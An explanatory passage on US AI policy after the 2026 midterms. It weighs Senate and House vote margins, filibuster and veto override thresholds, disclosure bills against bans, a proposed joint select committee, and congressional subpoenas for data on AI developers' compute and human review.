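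The new Congress will be friendlier to regulation. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published the day after the midterms, Hashim (2026) wrote that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. He thought this made strong AI legislation much more likely, although AI had decided few votes. According to Newsroom America, he also expects a bill on frontier models to pass in early 2027 and thinks President Trump might sign it.

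Democrats still couldn't do this alone. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so with 56 seats they would need four Republicans. Britt and Lankford have already sponsored a disclosure bill, which suggests that four is realistic for a modest measure. Trump would also keep his veto, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. If everyone voted, overriding it would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. On Hashim's numbers, Democrats would need at least 29 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to reach those totals.

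With these margins, disclosure has a better chance than licensing or a ban. Obernolte's support for the FRONTIER Act shows that some Republicans will accept outside checks, but his office stresses that Congress must regulate "without undermining American innovation". Whitesides's bill already has a Republican co-leader and would require less of companies than ARI's proposal. Its sponsors could try to attach it to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defense authorization. Khanna's and Sanders's bans would be much less likely to attract enough Republicans to override a veto.

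The Democrats' victory could also make them less interested in a narrow disclosure law. Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters backed AI safeguards and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Democrats might therefore insist on binding standards and lose the Republican votes that a simpler reporting bill could have won. ARI would then face the same choice between passing disclosure quickly and holding out for the whole blueprint.

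In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls for a joint select committee to deal with the danger of automated AI research. The committee would bring together members of both chambers on an issue that already falls to several committees. This could concentrate expertise and help the House and Senate agree on one text. But Congress can also use a special committee to postpone a decision, and the one it set up in 2011 to reduce the federal deficit ended without an agreement.

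Congress can get some of the information even if no bill passes. Committees can hold hearings and subpoena companies' records, and a subpoena doesn't need the president's signature. A committee could ask each leading developer for its agents' share of compute and its rate of human review over the past year. The companies might fight the demand or use different definitions. One set of answers wouldn't replace quarterly disclosures, but it could give lawmakers a baseline before they decided what the law should require.
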